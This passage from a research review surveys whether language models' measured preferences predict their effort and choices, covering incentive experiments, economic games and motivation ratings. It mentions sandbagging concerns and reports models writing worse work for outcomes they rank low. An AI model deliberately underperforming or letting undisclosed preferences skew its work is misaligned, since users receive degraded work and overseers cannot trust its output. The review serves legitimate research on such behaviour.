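Slama and colleagues also kept reasoning to the minimum that each company's settings allowed. They were interested in the subject because of concerns about sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. But a plan to underperform might require more reasoning than these models could do before answering, and the researchers state in a revised abstract that they did not measure sandbagging directly.

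### Offering an outcome the model ranks highly

Extra effort can do little to improve a model's answers to the BoolQ questions, because a model that can read the passage will usually answer correctly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman chose tasks that a model can do better or worse: writing persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translating from Chinese into English.

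They tested seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. For each model, they fitted utilities to forced choices between outcomes of four types: saving the lives of people of a given religion, saving the lives of people from a given country, saving the lives of animals of a given species, and US policy proposals. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. The models almost always ranked saving more lives of one kind above saving fewer.

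The model then wrote two versions of a piece. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. One outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. For example, a model might write about replacing street parking with bike lanes, once to save 60 giant pandas and once to save a single cockroach. Three other language models judged which version was better without seeing the outcomes, and they saw each pair in both orders.

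The judges called 4,535 of 8,400 such comparisons ties. In the rest, the piece written for the higher-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. No combination of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Zhou and Ackerman ran the same kind of comparison with other changes to the prompt.

| Prompt whose wins are counted | Compared with | Share of untied comparisons won | 95% interval |
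|---|---|---|---|
| Urges the model to do its best | No such urging | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Offers a high-ranked outcome | Offers a low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Offers a high-ranked outcome | Offers healthcare at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Offers a harmful outcome | Offers no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

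Urging the model to do its best improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, the researchers' own post about the experiment, quotes part of the instruction: "Do not produce a default or merely adequate essay." This instruction made essays 17 words longer on average and reports on technical failures 66 words longer. For high-ranked outcomes, the increases were less than one word for essays and less than two for reports.

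Even if the language-model judges reward length, that wouldn't explain all of the improvement. A fourth model scored the pieces on specific qualities, such as the depth of an essay's argument or the fluency of a translation. After a correction for length, several of these scores also rose under the instruction. High-ranked outcomes did not reliably improve any of these scores.

### Which explanations the controls exclude

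Compared with the same prompt, the instruction to try harder improved the models' work, while high-ranked outcomes did not. The models therefore had room for an incentive to improve their work, and the judges could detect an improvement.

Zhou and Ackerman also ran checks on standard benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming, where high-ranked outcomes again made no reliable difference to scores. These checks are weaker evidence than they seem because, according to the researchers' post, even a strong appeal for effort did not improve scores on three of the benchmarks, so an incentive had little chance of doing so there.

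The lack of an effect is probably not due to the outcomes being too close in utility. If it were, the higher-ranked outcome should have won more often as the utility gap widened, but there was no significant trend across the full range of gaps. The high-ranked outcomes also included saving 1,000 people of one religion, and the low-ranked ones included saving a single person of another. If a preference for saving 1,000 lives over one doesn't change a model's work, a weak preference between two countries is unlikely to.

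The models normally wrote without reasoning first, so they might not have taken in what was at stake. But when Zhou and Ackerman turned reasoning on for the essays, high-ranked outcomes still had no effect.

A reader of their post suggested that the models could tell the sponsor was fictional. The researchers replied that harmful outcomes, such as research into biological weapons that target particular ethnic groups, appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the models' work. They also had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 read the models' reasoning, which found signs of belief much more often than signs of suspicion.

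The results for harmful outcomes show that models take account of the sponsor's sentence, at least when it describes something terrible, but not that they believe it. Developers train models to avoid helping with biological weapons, so a model might write a shorter, more guarded essay whenever its prompt mentions them, whether or not it thinks the essay could help fund them. Researchers could test this by having the sponsor fund work to *prevent* biological weapons. If the essays got worse again, the models would be reacting to the mention of the weapons rather than to the consequence of the funding.

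Another possibility is that training has taught the models to work equally hard whoever benefits. The instruction to try harder shows that the models were holding something back, but they could hold back the same amount for every cause. Slama and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their own small effects and note that a preference suppressed by training for helpfulness could still emerge where that training is weaker. The prompts may also have encouraged equal treatment, since they included an instruction to focus solely on the topic of the essay or the content of the task.

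Zhou and Ackerman did not test any people, so we don't know how people would behave in this experiment. A professional translator might produce the same translation whether it benefited pandas or cockroaches, and nobody would conclude that she doesn't care about animals. The null result shows that these rankings do not work as incentives in this kind of task, but it is weaker evidence for the post's suggestion that researchers should assume by default that these models have no desires.

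### Good outcomes and bad ones

Most of the low-ranked outcomes in this experiment were still good. Qwen3.6 Plus ranked saving one Norwegian near the bottom of its list for countries, but presumably not because it preferred Norwegians to die. The experiment therefore mostly compared outcomes that were more worth working for with outcomes that were less worth working for.

The policy proposals were the main exception. Several models put a nationwide ban on abortion or a wider use of the death penalty at the bottom of their rankings. In the 10% of comparisons with the widest utility gaps, the high-ranked outcome won 57.3% of the time. According to the post, this result came entirely from the policy proposals, apparently because models wrote worse for policies they ranked very low.

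Together with the results for harmful outcomes, this suggests that models may do worse work for things they object to but no better work for things they rank highly. A fitted utility scale can't show where objection begins, because its zero is arbitrary. Researchers could add "nothing changes" to the list of outcomes and check whether work quality falls only for outcomes ranked below it. If it does, the rankings would predict some behavior, but only for low-ranked outcomes.

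The effect might also depend on the task. Harmful outcomes lowered the win rate most for grant abstracts, to 29.9%. Grant abstracts also had the highest win rate for high-ranked outcomes, at 53.8%, although the interval (49.5% to 58.3%) includes chance. A larger experiment on grant abstracts alone would be the best way to look for a small effect.

### Games with a partner

A preference could show up only as extra effort in the writing tasks, but in a game it can affect which move a model chooses. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tests whether preferences measured with standard economic questions predict how Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B play.

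The questions came from 15 sets, ten of which were established in research on people. They asked a model to divide money between itself and someone else, or to choose between money and a benefit to the environment. The games lasted one to five rounds, and each player received ten tokens per round. The partner was a simple program, and the prompt included its rule.

In the public goods game, a player decided how many tokens to contribute to a common project that benefited both players. In the collective-risk game, both players could lose part of what they kept if their combined contributions fell short of a threshold. In the common-pool game, they drew on a shared stock that could collapse if they took too much. Every game also had stated environmental effects.

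Abels and colleagues described a model's preferences in both settings with one formula:

$$U = w_m\big[(1-a)X + aY\big] - w_q\,|X-Y| + w_e E$$

Here $X$ is the model's own money, $Y$ is its partner's and $E$ is the effect on the environment. The weights $w_m$, $w_q$ and $w_e$ measure concern for money, equality and the environment, and $a$ is altruism, the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner.

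Suppose that each token a player contributes in the public goods game returns 0.6 tokens to that player and gives the partner 0.7. The player then loses 0.4 tokens for each one contributed. If only money matters, a player with $a = 0.5$ values the change at $0.5 \times 0.7 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.15$ and contributes everything, while a player with $a = 0$ values it at −0.4 and contributes nothing.

With no instructions about what to value, all three models had an altruism of about 0.5 on the standard questions, so they valued their partner's money as much as their own. Their altruism was close to zero in all three games. In the games, the models also put much less weight on the environment.

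Abels and colleagues used the preferences fitted to the standard questions to predict each model's choices in the final round. All three models earned more for themselves than predicted in every game. Muse and Qwen were especially selfish in the public goods game, where they kept most of the money and left their partners with little.

Low altruism didn't always hurt the partner. In the collective-risk game, a player who cares only about its own money may still contribute enough to avoid the loss, which protects both players. An observer who saw only that game might mistake this self-interest for generosity, which is a good reason to use several games.

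### Allowing for mistakes

In a game with several rounds, a model that keeps every token may be selfish, or it may care about its partner but fail to think about later rounds. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated the models' preferences together with five departures from perfect planning: giving less weight to later rounds, sometimes looking only one round ahead, choosing imprecisely between moves of similar value, tending to repeat the last move, and occasionally moving at random.

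Allowing for random moves greatly affects a fitted model's score. A model that assumes perfect play gives every inferior move almost no chance, so a single mistake by the player lowers its score sharply. If the model assumes that the player moves at random 11% of the time, each of the 11 possible contributions has at least a 1% chance, and a mistake lowers the score only slightly.

The full model generally predicted held-out choices better than one that assumed perfect play. Abels and colleagues also instructed the language models to value particular things. Values estimated from play gave better predictions than the instructed values, even when both sets of predictions allowed for mistakes.

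Despite this improvement, the standard questions still predicted play poorly. In the final round, the models earned more for themselves than those questions predicted, even though the predictions allowed for imprecise and random choices. Poor planning can't explain the gap, because the final round has no later rounds to plan for.

The format may explain some of it. In the final round of the public goods game, the partner's contribution doesn't depend on what the model does in that round, so the model is choosing from a list of 11 ways to divide money and affect the environment, much as it does in the standard questions. Researchers could present the same list both as a move in a game and as a question about sharing. If the answers differed, the word "game" might be prompting the model to try to win. Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game and acknowledge that they don't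 know how much the wording matters.

Abels and colleagues fitted their model to one game and used it, without adjustment, to predict choices in a second. In most cases, it predicted the actual move at least as often as a benchmark that was given the instructed values and assumed perfect play. Fitting the model to the collective-risk game gave the best predictions for the other two games.

These predictions come from models that were told what to value, and each model had the same instructions in both games. The result may therefore show that models follow an instruction similarly across games, which isn't evidence that they have preferences of their own. Even this consistency was limited, since models told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.98 in the collective-risk game and only 0.42 in the common-pool game. The models without instructions are better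 evidence that preferences carry over, because their altruism was close to zero in every game.

### When preferences carry over

Preferences have predicted behavior best when the later task calls for nearly the same judgment, as with donation advice. Similarly, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* argues that earlier questionnaire studies found gaps between what models report and what they do partly because they asked about broad personality traits, which only weakly predict specific behavior even in people. The paper compares such questions with ones about a model's intention to do a specific thing.

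A model's ratings of tasks also predict which task it will do. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated how motivated they were to do individual tasks. In separate sessions, they chose between two tasks and had to carry out the one they picked. The larger the difference between their ratings of two tasks, the more likely they were to choose the higher-rated one. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task an average of 12 points higher than the other.

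A reader raised this result as an objection to Zhou and Ackerman's post. The reply was that a model's rating of how much it would like a task may be a prediction of how well it will perform. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the consequences of success. Their experiment is therefore a stricter test of whether a model works toward an outcome, while the ratings are more useful for predicting which tasks it will choose.

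Whether a model's preferences predict its behavior may depend partly on whether the task calls for a choice or for effort. A slight preference can settle which of two recipients a model recommends, but a model assigned an essay in favor of bike lanes has to argue for them whatever the prize. This distinction doesn't explain the games, where models chose how to divide money and still departed from the preferences they had shown on the standard questions. Preferences also seem to predict behavior better when the task poses similar questions about similar options.

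An agent's instructions leave many choices open. A purchasing agent, for example, might have to choose between suppliers that offer the same price and quality but are in different countries. Researchers could give an agent many such orders without asking what it thinks of the countries, then compare its purchases with its ranking of them. Unlike the GAIA and Cybench tests, this comparison would not depend on the agent working harder for countries it prefers.

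An unwanted preference could do harm most easily when a user asks the model to choose. Zhou and Ackerman's paper concludes that apparently misaligned preferences are "not necessarily a safety concern", while their post makes the stronger claim that they are "likely not a safety concern". The paper's wording is easier to defend, because a model that ranks people by nationality may write equally good essays for all of them and still favor some when a user asks whom to help.
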